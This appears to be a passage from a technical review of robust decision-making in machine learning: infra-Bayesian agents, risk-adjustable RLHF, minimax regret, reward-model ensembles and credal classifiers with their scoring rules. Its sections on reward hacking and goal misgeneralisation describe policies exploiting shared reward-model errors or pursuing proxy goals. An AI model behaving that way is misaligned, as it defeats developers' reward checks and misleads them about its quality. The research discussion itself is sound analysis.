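D(ε) is roughly the reward per round that the agent may be giving up because it can't yet distinguish between hypotheses from its data. The better its predictions, the smaller ε is. α limits the agent's total overestimate of its rewards. Overestimation is a separate problem when hypotheses are sets. Suppose the true hypothesis allows any reward of at least 0.7, the agent predicts 0.9, and the action yields 0.8. The prediction fits the hypothesis perfectly but is still too high.

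When an agent moves between S states by choosing among A actions in T episodes of length H, Appel and Kosoy get regret of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The earlier bound grew like T^(2/3) instead of √T, but it depended less on the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, the new bound is smaller only after about 20 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms and putting rewards on the same scale. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, so the result concerns how much data an agent needs and does not yet provide a practical method.

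### The experiments of May 2026

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a working agent for small problems. To check it, they gave it a single a-measure and compared it with a Bayesian agent on four problems, each with two possible actions. The two agents behaved identically, as the theory predicts.

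In the next test, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It can lose at most 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, while an agent that always chooses the first can lose up to 0.5.

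The Bayesian agents in this comparison were easy to beat because they were certain that the truth lay at one corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing here. It would stay with the second arm even if the first gave a higher reward in every round, so its regret against the better arm could grow indefinitely, although it has no regret by its own worst-case standard.

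They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box containing $1. The infra-Bayesian agent took only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy. However, the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and evidential decision theory recommends the same choice.

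In the most informative test, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm is also a trap, with a small chance of paying −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky and prepares for the worse case. The Bayesian agents have a prior, which may be wrong. One kind always takes the action with the highest expected reward. The other uses *Thompson sampling*, drawing a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acting as if it were true.

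| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
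| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent had a large advantage only over agents with a badly wrong prior. In mostly risky worlds, an ordinary Bayesian agent with a correct prior matched it exactly. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. A regret of 39.6 means it chose the worse arm 99 times, apparently out of 100 rounds. It did avoid every catastrophe in these worlds, while the Bayesian agents had a catastrophe rate of 1.5%.

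The comparison leaves out a moderately cautious Bayesian agent. The regrets imply that the trapped arm gave a reward of −1,000 about once in 100 pulls, an average loss of 10 per pull. The arm's advantage in a safe world is only 0.4 per pull. An agent that knew which arm gave the higher reward would therefore avoid the trapped arm if it assigned risky worlds a probability above about 4%. A prior of 10% or 50% on risky worlds would have prevented most of the losses there, but would have caused the same excessive caution in safe worlds.

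## Does the approach carry over to language models and uncertain reward functions?

The approach partly carries over. A developer can train one language model for a range of attitudes to risk, and in published results it performs about as well as separate models, although some of the figures need checking. Replacing a single reward function with a set of candidates also helps, but only against errors that the candidates don't share.

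### What human feedback leaves open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has three stages. The developer first fine-tunes a language model on good examples. Annotators then compare pairs of its responses, and the developer fits a *reward model* r that gives higher scores to the responses they prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the model's policy π, which is its probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x, to maximise

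E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the relative entropy between the new policy and the original one, and β sets how strongly it discourages drifting away.

This objective is precise, but the data don't fully determine it. Annotators disagree, so someone has to decide whose preferences count. Several reward models can fit the same comparisons and still score new responses differently. Because the objective is an average, many excellent responses can offset a rare harmful one, so someone also has to decide how much weight rare harm deserves.

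### One policy for every level of caution

Liu and colleagues deal with the last of these choices. For each prompt, their policy maximises the CVaR of a response's reward minus its share of the penalty, taken over the responses the policy might give.

Suppose one policy gives a response worth 8 with probability 0.9 and a harmful response worth −2 otherwise, while another always gives a response worth 6. The first has the higher average, 7. But for λ up to 0.9 its CVaR is 8 − 1/(1 − λ), which drops below 6 when λ exceeds 0.5. A user more cautious than that should prefer the second policy.

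An earlier method, risk-averse RLHF, fixes λ before training, ranks the sampled responses by reward and learns from the worst ones. Liu and colleagues use the threshold form of CVaR instead, turned round for rewards:

CVaR_λ(G) = max over s of { s − E[ max(s − G, 0) ] / (1 − λ) }

The best threshold s depends on the prompt and on λ, so a small second network learns to predict it. If the fraction of sampled responses that fall below the threshold is less than 1 − λ, the update raises the threshold, and if it is greater, the update lowers it. The policy gets the same credit for every response above the threshold, however good. For a response below it, the shortfall is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 at λ = 0.9.

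Each training step uses eight prompts, with 32 responses per prompt. It draws the level for each prompt uniformly from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

Liu and colleagues tried three ways of feeding λ to the model. The simplest is to put an instruction in front of the prompt that gives the level and explains it. The other two change the weights, either in the output layer or in the attention layers, which combine information from different words. Both keep the original weights W and add five small learned corrections:

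W(λ) = W + Σₖ mₖ(λ) · ΔWₖ

A small gating network turns λ into the shares mₖ, which add up to 1. Changing the weights worked better than giving instructions, and changing the attention layers worked slightly better than changing the output layer. Using one correction instead of five lowered the score at λ = 0.8 on a test of harmful responses from 8.54 to 7.34. This must be partly because a single correction always has a share of 1, so the policy can't respond to λ. Sixteen corrections improved the average score by only 0.4%.

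### Levels between the training levels

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound for levels that the policy never saw in training. Let V(λ) be the policy's CVaR averaged over prompts, and V*(λ) the best attainable value. If the gap between them is at most ε at every training level, and neighbouring training levels are at most h apart, then at every level in the training range

V*(λ) − V(λ) ≤ ε + 2Lh

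To prove this, they move from λ to the nearest training level. The best attainable value changes by at most Lh on the way, the gap at the training level is at most ε, and the policy's own value changes by at most Lh on the way back. The constant is

L = (B + βL_π + B · L_π/2) / (1 − λ_max)

where B is the range of G, L_π limits how fast the log-probability of any response can change with λ, and λ_max is the highest training level. The proof of IRO's excess-risk bound lacked a smoothness assumption of this kind.

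However, the bound is uninformative for the levels used in the experiments. Since λ_max is 0.9, L is at least 10B, and with h = 0.2 the term 2Lh is at least 4B, but no policy can fall short of the best by more than B. Reducing the term to a tenth of B would take at least 161 training levels. The bound also depends on ε, which is unknown because the convergence theorem only shows that training approaches a point where no small step helps.

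In practice, filling the gaps between training levels was much easier than this suggests. Training on three levels (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9) instead of five lowered the score at λ = 0.8 only from 8.54 to 8.49. Leaving out the low end of the range lowered scores there more. At λ = 0.2, a policy trained only on 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 scored 9.01, compared with 9.19 for the policy trained on all five levels.

### Results on three models

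The main test measures harmful responses in 19 categories, and higher scores mean safer responses. Liu and colleagues ran it on two research models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, and on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all small by the standards of 2026. The table gives scores at two levels not used in training. Scores typically varied by about 0.2 between runs.

| Method | 70M, λ = 0.8 | 70M, λ = 0.2 | 2.8B, λ = 0.8 | 2.8B, λ = 0.2 | Llama, λ = 0.8 | Llama, λ = 0.2 |
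|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to an untuned model | 0.98 | 1.63 | 1.03 | 1.68 | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Logit mixing | 7.20 | 8.54 | 7.19 | 8.66 | 7.26 | 8.73 |
| One policy trained at λ = 0.9 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 8.53 | 9.19 | 8.59 | 9.25 |
| Separate policy for each tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 8.57 | 9.35 | 8.63 | 9.42 |
| Single adjustable policy | 8.54 | 9.19 | 8.61 | 9.38 | 8.68 | 9.44 |

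The adjustable policy matches the separate policies to within the noise. Liu and colleagues also used another language model, Gemma 4, to judge the safety of the Pythia-70M responses. It rated the separate policies' responses safer than the adjustable policy's in 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons.

Logit mixing averages the logits of two separately trained policies, which amounts to multiplying their probabilities and rescaling, so it rarely produces a response that both policies avoid. Suppose a cautious policy refuses a request 98% of the time and a permissive one answers in full 98% of the time, while each gives a careful partial answer 1% of the time. An equal mixture gives the partial answer only about 5% of the time, although a moderately cautious user may want that answer.

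Changing the setting, λ, does affect the adjustable policy. When Liu and colleagues varied only λ and always scored the worst fifth of responses, the score fell from 8.55 at λ = 0.84 to 6.12 at λ = 0.54. But this test gives little reason to adjust λ, because the policy trained at λ = 0.9 scores within 0.06 of the adjustable one at every tested level on Pythia-70M, and within 0.19 on the larger models. More caution should make answers less helpful, but this test doesn't measure helpfulness.

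Adjusting λ looks more useful in a second test, where the model completes film reviews and earns reward for positive sentiment. On Pythia-70M at λ = 0.8, the adjustable policy scored 0.67, compared with 0.66 for the policy trained at λ = 0.9 and 0.29 for the policy trained at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.2, their scores were 0.90, 0.79 and 0.89, respectively. But the standard deviation between runs was also about 0.2 in this test.

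The results for the larger models add less evidence than they appear to. For each model, the five policies with a fixed level have 20 published scores on the harm test. All 20 are exactly 0.05 higher for Pythia-2.8B than for Pythia-70M. For Llama, 18 are exactly 0.11 higher than for Pythia-70M, and the other two are 0.12 higher. Separately trained models whose scores vary by 0.2 between runs would not produce this pattern. Until someone explains it or reruns the published code, the larger models' scores can't count as independent confirmation, and the small model's scores should be checked too.

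### Who sets λ for a chatbot?

Like IRO, Liu and colleagues' method lets the user choose λ after training. But it fixes the distribution over the levels in advance, so it counts as precise learning under Singh and colleagues' definition. Its λ also covers only the risk that the policy happens to sample a poor response, because the reward model and the mix of prompts stay fixed.

In the hospital example, the doctor who set λ also had to live with the results, but a chatbot user may want to harm someone else. For a prompt about how to poison a boss, the response's score fell from 4.53 at λ = 0.8 to −2.29 at λ = 0.2. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers restrict users in high-stakes fields to a tested range of λ and log their choices. This is sensible, but it gives part of the decision back to the developer. The researchers also acknowledge that there is no accepted procedure for choosing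 a level. Studies in the energy sector, for example, often just try standard values between 0.9 and 0.99.

Another response is to leave the attitude to risk open even when the system is in use. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) do this for simulated vehicles in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*. They object that a single CVaR level ignores every outcome outside the tail. Their vehicle predicts a range of outcomes for each action, considers a set of ways to weight them, and picks the action that does best under the least favourable weighting. They report fewer collisions and more completed tasks. However, someone still has to choose the set of weightings, and the worst-case rule turns that set into one fixed attitude to risk, which the operator cannot adjust.

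### Whose preferences count?

Suppose two equally large groups of annotators compare responses with a standard alternative. Response A wins 90% of the time in one group and 30% in the other, while response B wins 60% of the time in both. Both responses average 60%, so a developer who looks only at averages can't tell the divisive response from the broadly acceptable one. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, argue that standard methods align models with a fictitious average human for this reason.

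They start from a method called Nash learning from human feedback, which does without a reward model. Two policies each produce a response, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response. With the usual penalty for drifting, the equilibrium is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( w(y)/β )

where w(y) is the average probability that y beats a response drawn from π* itself. Horwitz and colleagues replace this average with a risk measure such as CVaR, so that a response which sometimes loses badly gets a lower w.

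Horwitz and colleagues prove that a developer using a risk measure can still find the equilibrium by training one policy against itself, so only one copy of the model is needed. Otherwise, training could have taken much more computation. This method works in the original game because the two players' payoffs always add up to 1. With a risk measure, the two players' values don't always add up to 1. If each player wins half the time, for example, the mean of the worst half of outcomes is 0 for both, so the values add up to 0. The method still works because adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the risk measure, so both players still rank their possible responses in the same order.

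They report no significant drop in how often people prefer the new policies, and better results on safety, including for kinds of harm held out of training. Their framework allows for caution about prompts, sampled responses, groups of annotators and opponents' responses, but the main analysis uses only caution about opponents' responses. This protects against strong opposing responses but does not prevent the neglect of a minority of annotators. Preventing that would also require data on who made each comparison. The developer again chooses the degree of caution before training.

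### Minimax regret when the goal is ambiguous

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal that only happened to fit the training situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze.

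If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes and reaching it earns a reward of 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner earns 0.99 on average. Training that only has to get within 0.01 of the optimum may stop there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere is no larger than the margin training allows.

Minimising the highest regret over all mazes prevents the mouse from learning to seek the corner, because a corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in any maze where the cheese is elsewhere. A policy within ε of the lowest possible maximum regret is provably also within ε of the optimum under *every* distribution of mazes. The proof assumes that the mouse sees the whole maze, so a perfect policy has no regret in any maze. The lowest possible maximum regret is therefore zero, and the trained policy has a regret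 of at most ε in each maze.

Maximising the worst reward instead would fail if even one maze had the cheese walled off, because every policy would then have a worst reward of 0. Such a maze doesn't affect minimax regret, which compares each policy with the best possible one in the same maze. For the same reason, minimax regret doesn't penalise a model merely for doing badly at a hospital where every model does badly.

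In their experiments, ordinary training on this task taught the mouse to seek the corner until about 10% of the mazes had cheese elsewhere. Methods that searched for high-regret mazes succeeded with 1%. Given the exact regret, the most flexible method succeeded in all three test environments at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. But calculating exact regret requires knowing the best attainable result. When the same method had to estimate regret from the best result so far, it did worse than ordinary training on a harder task with keys and chests, because good results were too rare there to show how much better the mouse could do.

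Abdel Sadek and colleagues train with a set of environments, and the reward for the true goal has to be reliable in all of them. Developers of language models rarely have such a reward, and the paper leaves uncertainty about the goal itself to future work.

Suppose we use minimax regret with two candidate goals, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner", each worth 1. If the cheese isn't in the corner, a mouse that goes to only one place has a regret of 1 under the other goal. If it can visit both, and the delay reduces the second's value by 0.2, its highest regret is 0.2. Minimax regret therefore selects visiting both, which works tolerably well for either goal. If the mouse has time for only one, the rule gives no way to identify which goal the designer meant, so the best the mouse can do is toss a coin, with an expected regret of 0.5 under each goal.

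### Several reward models instead of one

For language models, the usual set of goals is an ensemble of reward models, which the developer trains on the same comparisons with different random seeds. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three ways to combine them: average the scores, use the worst one, or reduce the average where the models disagree. The worst-case version treats the ensemble S as a set of candidates and maximises

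min over r in S of E_π[ r(x, y) ]

These methods are meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. The main objection is that all the candidates may have the same error. In this invented example, three reward models score three responses:

| Response | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
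| Exploits an error in r₁ | 12 | 4 | 4 | 6.7 | 4 |
| Exploits an error in all three | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 9 |

If only the first two responses were available, the worst-case rule would select the correct one, while r₁ alone and the average would both select the exploit. Once the third response is available, the average and the worst-case rule both select it. Penalising disagreement doesn't help, because the reward models give that response the same score. The same problem arose with the coloured digits, because the colour rule was better under every distribution in the credal set.

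*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can give very different rewards once a policy trains against them. Tuning a policy to one reward model didn't improve its score from another trained on the same data. Ensembles of reward models reduced this problem, and they worked better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But even these more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because some exploits worked on every member.

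*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of both findings. If the reward models are right on average and their errors are independent, the loss from using an ensemble of n models shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Models that developers fine-tune from the same base may share errors, however, and these remain. The standard formula for the variance of an average shows how much this matters. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

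σ² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

With ρ = 0.5, averaging four models reduces the variance by 37.5%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. The formula also leaves out any error that is the same in every model every time, which averaging doesn't reduce.

Reducing the computation that ensembles need tends to make this worse. One method that *UMM-RM* reviews saves computation by having all the reward models share one network except for their final layers. In another study it reviews, ensembles whose members differed in more than the final layer were better at preventing reward hacking.

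Correlation measured before training may also be misleading, because training moves the policy towards whatever responses score well. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that different seeds, or even different models, don't guarantee different errors on the responses that optimisation reaches.

According to the same paper, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that asking annotators for new comparisons where reward models disagree did no better than choosing comparisons at random. Even a better version of this method would miss errors that all the models share, since those cause no disagreement.

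## How can a model that returns a set of predictions be scored?

Once the doctor has set λ, an adjustable model gives a single prediction. Other methods return a set, such as "the probability of malignancy is between 0.7 and 1" or "either a cyst or a benign tumour". Comparing such a model with an ordinary one requires deciding how much credit a vague but correct answer deserves. The operator's needs can determine this credit for sets of classes. Sets of probabilities are harder to score, because no ordinary score gives forecasters a reason to report their sets honestly.

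### Training on credal labels

Wang and Chau's pessimistic-optimistic credal classifier (POCC) learns from sets and also returns them. Suppose seven of ten radiologists call a mass malignant, two call it a benign tumour and one calls it a cyst. An ordinary network would train on the majority label or on the shares (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). POCC keeps only the largest share and treats it as a lower limit, so the label becomes the set of all distributions that give "malignant" a probability of at least 0.7. This is an ε-contamination set with ε = 0.3, where ε is the remaining probability that can go to any class, including "malignant".

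Now suppose that both output layers, or *heads*, currently predict (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, which charges minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The worst label in the set puts the free 30% on the class that the head considers least likely, and the best label puts it on the likeliest:

- Pessimistic head: label (0.7, 0, 0.3), loss −0.7 · ln 0.6 − 0.3 · ln 0.1 = 1.05
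- Optimistic head: label (1, 0, 0), loss −ln 0.6 = 0.51

Finding these labels takes one pass through the list of classes, so most of the extra computing comes from the second head.

If the network is flexible enough, the pessimistic head ends up at (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) for this scan and the optimistic head at (1, 0, 0). The prediction is the line segment between them. When an operator needs a single distribution, POCC gives the midpoint, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Its uncertainty score is the total variation distance between the two heads' outputs, which is 0.3 here.

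In this ideal case, the score equals the share of radiologists who disagreed with the majority. An ordinary network that had learned the shares (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) would give the same score, 0.3, if we subtracted its highest probability from one. Any advantage of POCC's score must therefore come from how the two heads learn from limited data. The segment also does not contain the radiologists' actual shares, because every point on it splits the remaining probability equally between the other two classes.

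Besides total variation, a common measure of width is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. For a yes-or-no question, the probability ranges 0.3 to 0.7 and 0 to 0.4 are equally wide in total variation, but the entropy difference is 0.12 bits for the first and 0.97 bits for the second. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, criticise the entropy difference for lacking a clear meaning and instead use half the largest distance between any two members of the set.

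### How well POCC performed

Wang and Chau tested POCC on small photographs of ten kinds of objects, with about 50 annotators for each training image. The table shows five of the seven methods. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual success rates. "Accuracy with rejection" is the accuracy on the cases left after the model sets aside its most uncertain ones, averaged over all rejection rates.

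| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy with rejection | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POCC | 87.0% | 2.9% | 97.1% | 86.0 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 87.0% | 4.3% | 96.9% | 77.6 |
| Dropout (five random variants of one network) | 85.6% | 0.9% | 96.6% | 71.0 |
| DAPPr (one network) | 86.6% | 6.9% | 97.2% | 68.3 |
| Decalibration | 84.3% | 1.0% | 94.9% | 35.4 |

POCC did about as well as the ensemble while using only one network, which is a useful saving. Its lead in the combined score means less, because that score depends on which methods are compared. It rescales each of the three measures so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages them. Adding a poor method with 50% accuracy, 60% accuracy with rejection and an average calibration error would shrink the existing differences in accuracy to almost nothing on the new scale. Dropout would then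 overtake POCC by about 98% to 92%, judging by the average figures.

The largest gains came when the labels were another network's predictions. With 100 classes of objects, POCC reached 77.2% accuracy and a calibration error of 10.6%, compared with 72.7% and 29.9% for the ensemble. But Wang and Chau had deliberately softened these predictions, which makes a network that copies them underconfident. POCC's midpoint moves back towards certainty, as when a share of 0.7 became 0.85 above, so part of the gain in calibration probably comes from undoing the softening. In another test with 100 classes, they took 5% of the probability from the correct label and spread it over the other classes. The ensemble was then more accurate (80.3% against 79.3%), but POCC had a much lower calibration error.

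The theoretical guarantee also covers only the midpoint. It assumes that the lower limit in each label is correct, which ten radiologists can't ensure. Its penalty for wide labels can also be large. If the network's raw scores lie between −5 and 5 and the average lower limit is 0.9, the penalty is 1.0. For comparison, guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.3.

These tests score the midpoint and the ranking by width, but they don't measure how good the set itself is. Wang and Chau say the set's coverage and calibration need a separate analysis.

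### Coverage and efficiency

One direct test is how often the set contains the true distribution. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, call this *coverage* and estimate the true distribution from many annotators' labels. They also measure *efficiency*, which is one minus the average width of the probability ranges for the classes. A set that contains every distribution has perfect coverage and zero efficiency. With three or more classes, POCC's segments would have almost no coverage, because a segment rarely passes exactly through the true distribution.

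Hofman and colleagues' own method, decalibration, adjusts a trained network without retraining it. The method shifts the network's raw score for one class, by the same amount for every input, until the likelihood of the training data falls to a chosen fraction of its original value. The lowest and highest probabilities that the class receives during these shifts become its range. For example, a simple model might give every patient a 30% probability of malignancy because 30 of 100 training patients had a malignant mass. With a fraction of 0.15, the range is about 22% to 39%. With 3,000 malignant masses among 10,000 patients, the range would be about 29% to 31%. The ranges therefore reflect how well the training data determine the probability, and a narrow range does not guarantee that the probability is accurate at a different hospital.

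On the ten-class photographs, decalibration gave better combinations of coverage and efficiency than three of the five competing methods, and users could choose almost any balance between coverage and efficiency. It was slightly worse at recognising images unlike the training data, but the competing methods needed ensembles of up to ten networks. Decalibration also works on large pretrained models that most users couldn't retrain.

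Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, build sets with guaranteed coverage. They need a finished model and a group of calibration cases, each labelled with a distribution q over the classes, such as the annotators' shares. Each pair of a case x and a distribution q gets the score

e(x, q) = Σₖ qₖ · E(x, k)

where E(x, k) rates how well class k fits the case. The simplest choice for E is the model's probability for class k. With 99 calibration scans and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, and the set for a new scan contains every distribution that scores at least as high. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the model predicts (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). Then (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.595 and belongs to the set, while (0.5, 0.5, 0) scores 0.475 and does not.

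The guarantee holds because a new scan from the same source as the calibration scans is equally likely to have a score at any of the 100 ranks, so its score falls below the threshold at most 10% of the time. This reasoning doesn't apply at a new hospital. Even at the old one, the guarantee holds on average over scans, and it concerns the distribution that a similar panel of annotators would produce, which may differ from the truth. The set can also be empty. If the model's prediction is as uncertain as (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), no distribution reaches the threshold of 0.5. The guarantee allows empty sets if they are rare enough.

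### Giving credit for a shortlist of classes

A doctor may find a shortlist of diagnoses more useful than a range of probabilities. *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets* (Corani and Zaffalon, 2008) presents a set-valued version of the standard "naive Bayes" classifier, which can return several classes when the data don't single one out.

The basic score for a set of predictions is *discounted accuracy*. A set of m classes earns x = 1/m if it contains the true class and 0 otherwise. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011), in *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*, derive this score from a betting game. The classifier has to bet on one class from its set, and its opponent may choose which class in the set is the true one. The best success rate the classifier can guarantee is 1/m, by picking at random.

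They also explain why this score is too strict. Imagine one physician who always lists every possible disease and another who always names a single disease at random. Both have the same average discounted accuracy, but the first makes no false promises. An operator who dislikes unpredictable results should therefore prefer the first. To allow for this, Zaffalon and colleagues apply a concave utility function to x. The two usual versions are

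u65(x) = −0.6x² + 1.6x

u80(x) = −1.2x² + 2.2x

Both scores give 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct single class. Each is named after the credit it gives a shortlist of two classes that includes the correct one.

| Correct answer | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two classes | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Three classes | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The choice between them can determine which model scores higher. Zaffalon and colleagues compared naive Bayes with its credal version on chess positions with two possible classes. The two models give the same answer whenever the credal one returns a single class, so their scores differ only on positions where it returns both. On those positions, the credal model scores higher if the credit for a two-class answer is greater than the accuracy of naive Bayes. (The paper prints this condition the wrong way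 round.) The last four columns, calculated from the published figures, show the credal model's lead in percentage points for different amounts of credit.

| Training cases | Undecided | Accuracy of naive Bayes there | Credit 0.50 | Credit 0.60 | Credit 0.65 | Credit 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 59% | −8.8 | +1.0 | +5.9 | +20.6 |
| 20 | 71% | 64% | −9.9 | −2.8 | +0.7 | +11.4 |
| 50 | 40% | 62% | −4.8 | −0.8 | +1.2 | +7.2 |
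| 100 | 22% | 60% | −2.2 | 0.0 | +1.1 | +4.4 |

With 20 training cases, the credal model can score much worse than naive Bayes, slightly better or much better on the same predictions, depending on how much credit a shortlist gets. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) reports both u65 and u80, so readers can at least see how much the result depends on that credit. But both give shortlists more credit than discounted accuracy does, so a credal model that wins under both may still be the wrong choice for an operator who has to act on one diagnosis.

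The case for extra credit also depends on how many predictions are scored together. Over 1,000 two-class cases, a model that always lists both classes earns exactly 500 points of discounted accuracy, while random guessing averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 16. A patient who gets a single diagnosis may care a lot about this unpredictability, but a hospital that looks only at its yearly total has little reason to. For the two utility functions that Zaffalon and colleagues analysed, the cautious model's advantage eventually disappears as the number of cases grows.

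A better approach is to infer the value of a two-class answer from users' preferences. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, 2026) describes a procedure that shows users the results of two classifiers and asks which they prefer. For example, one classifier names the correct class in 80% of cases and is wrong in the rest. The other names it in 65% of cases and gives two classes, one of them correct, in another 20%. The two classifiers are equally good if such a two-class answer is worth 0.75 of a correct single-class answer, so a user who prefers the second must value two-class answers more highly than that. Each question halves the remaining range, and five questions narrow it from 0.5–1 to a width of about 0.016. In experiments on standard data sets, the procedure converged to the target value after showing only a few cases,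 though real users may answer less consistently.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a metric for many kinds of classifiers that express uncertainty, and lets the user set the balance between accuracy and precision. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) extends the utility scores to cases where some errors are worse than others. For a patient with sepsis, a shortlist that includes flu could then score higher than one that contains only "healthy".

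None of these scores shows whether a shortlist results from a lack of information. Suppose a model correctly puts the probability of malignancy at exactly 0.6. Under u65, it scores an average of 0.60 by answering "malignant" and 0.65 by listing both classes, so it lists both, as would a model with no information. A score could distinguish the two models only if it applied to their probabilities.

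### Why ranges of probabilities are harder to score

One possible test is long-run calibration. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a series of probability ranges *imprecisely calibrated* if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower limits and the sum of the upper limits. Someone who forecasts a 20–40% chance of rain on each of ten days passes if it rains on two, three or four days. But a forecast of 0–100% always passes, so this test doesn't reward informative forecasts.

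Forecasters can score an interval for a quantity by penalizing both its width and any miss, because they later observe the quantity. SIPTA's *IP Scoring Rules*, slides from a summer school on imprecise probability, describe an *interval score* that adds the width of the interval to ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it. A forecast of 30 to 50 patients gets a penalty of 20 if 45 arrive and 50 if 53 arrive. An interval for the probability of rain can't be scored this way, because we observe only whether it rained, not the probability.

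A small example shows the difficulty. The Brier score, a proper scoring rule for single probabilities, penalizes a forecast probability of rain q by (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry. Suppose a model may also report "anything from 0 to 1", with a penalty c whatever the weather.

- If c is below 0.25, a forecaster who believes that the probability is exactly 0.5 should claim to know nothing, since the honest report has a penalty of 0.25 whether or not it rains.
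- If c is above 0.25, a forecaster who knows nothing should claim that the probability is exactly 0.5.
- If c is 0.25, the two reports always get the same penalty, so the score gives no reason to distinguish them.

Giving a set of predictions different penalties for rain and dry weather doesn't help. The penalties for exact forecasts form a continuous curve, from 0 for rain and 1 for dry weather to 1 for rain and 0 for dry weather. Any pair of penalties for the set is either on this curve, lower than some point on it in both kinds of weather, or higher than some point in both.

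A score is strictly proper if the honest report is always strictly the best. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no real-valued score is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts. The philosopher James Joyce held that beliefs are rational because of their closeness to the truth, and also that rational beliefs can be sets of probabilities. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalise the 2012 result slightly and use it to argue that these two views are incompatible.

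Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a related result. They call a score proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other under every distribution that the forecaster considers possible. Take a forecaster who considers every probability from 0 to 1 possible. These include certain rain and certain dry weather, so the report "0 to 1" must score at least as well as every other report in both cases. A forecaster who believes exactly 0.7 must also do at least as well by saying 0.7 as by saying "0 to 1". Both conditions can hold only if the two reports always get the same score. The same reasoning applies to nearly every other report, so a proper score has to be constant. (The printed theorem says that it must be constant for all forecasts. Strictly, the score could still penalise someone who called rain impossible if it then rained.)

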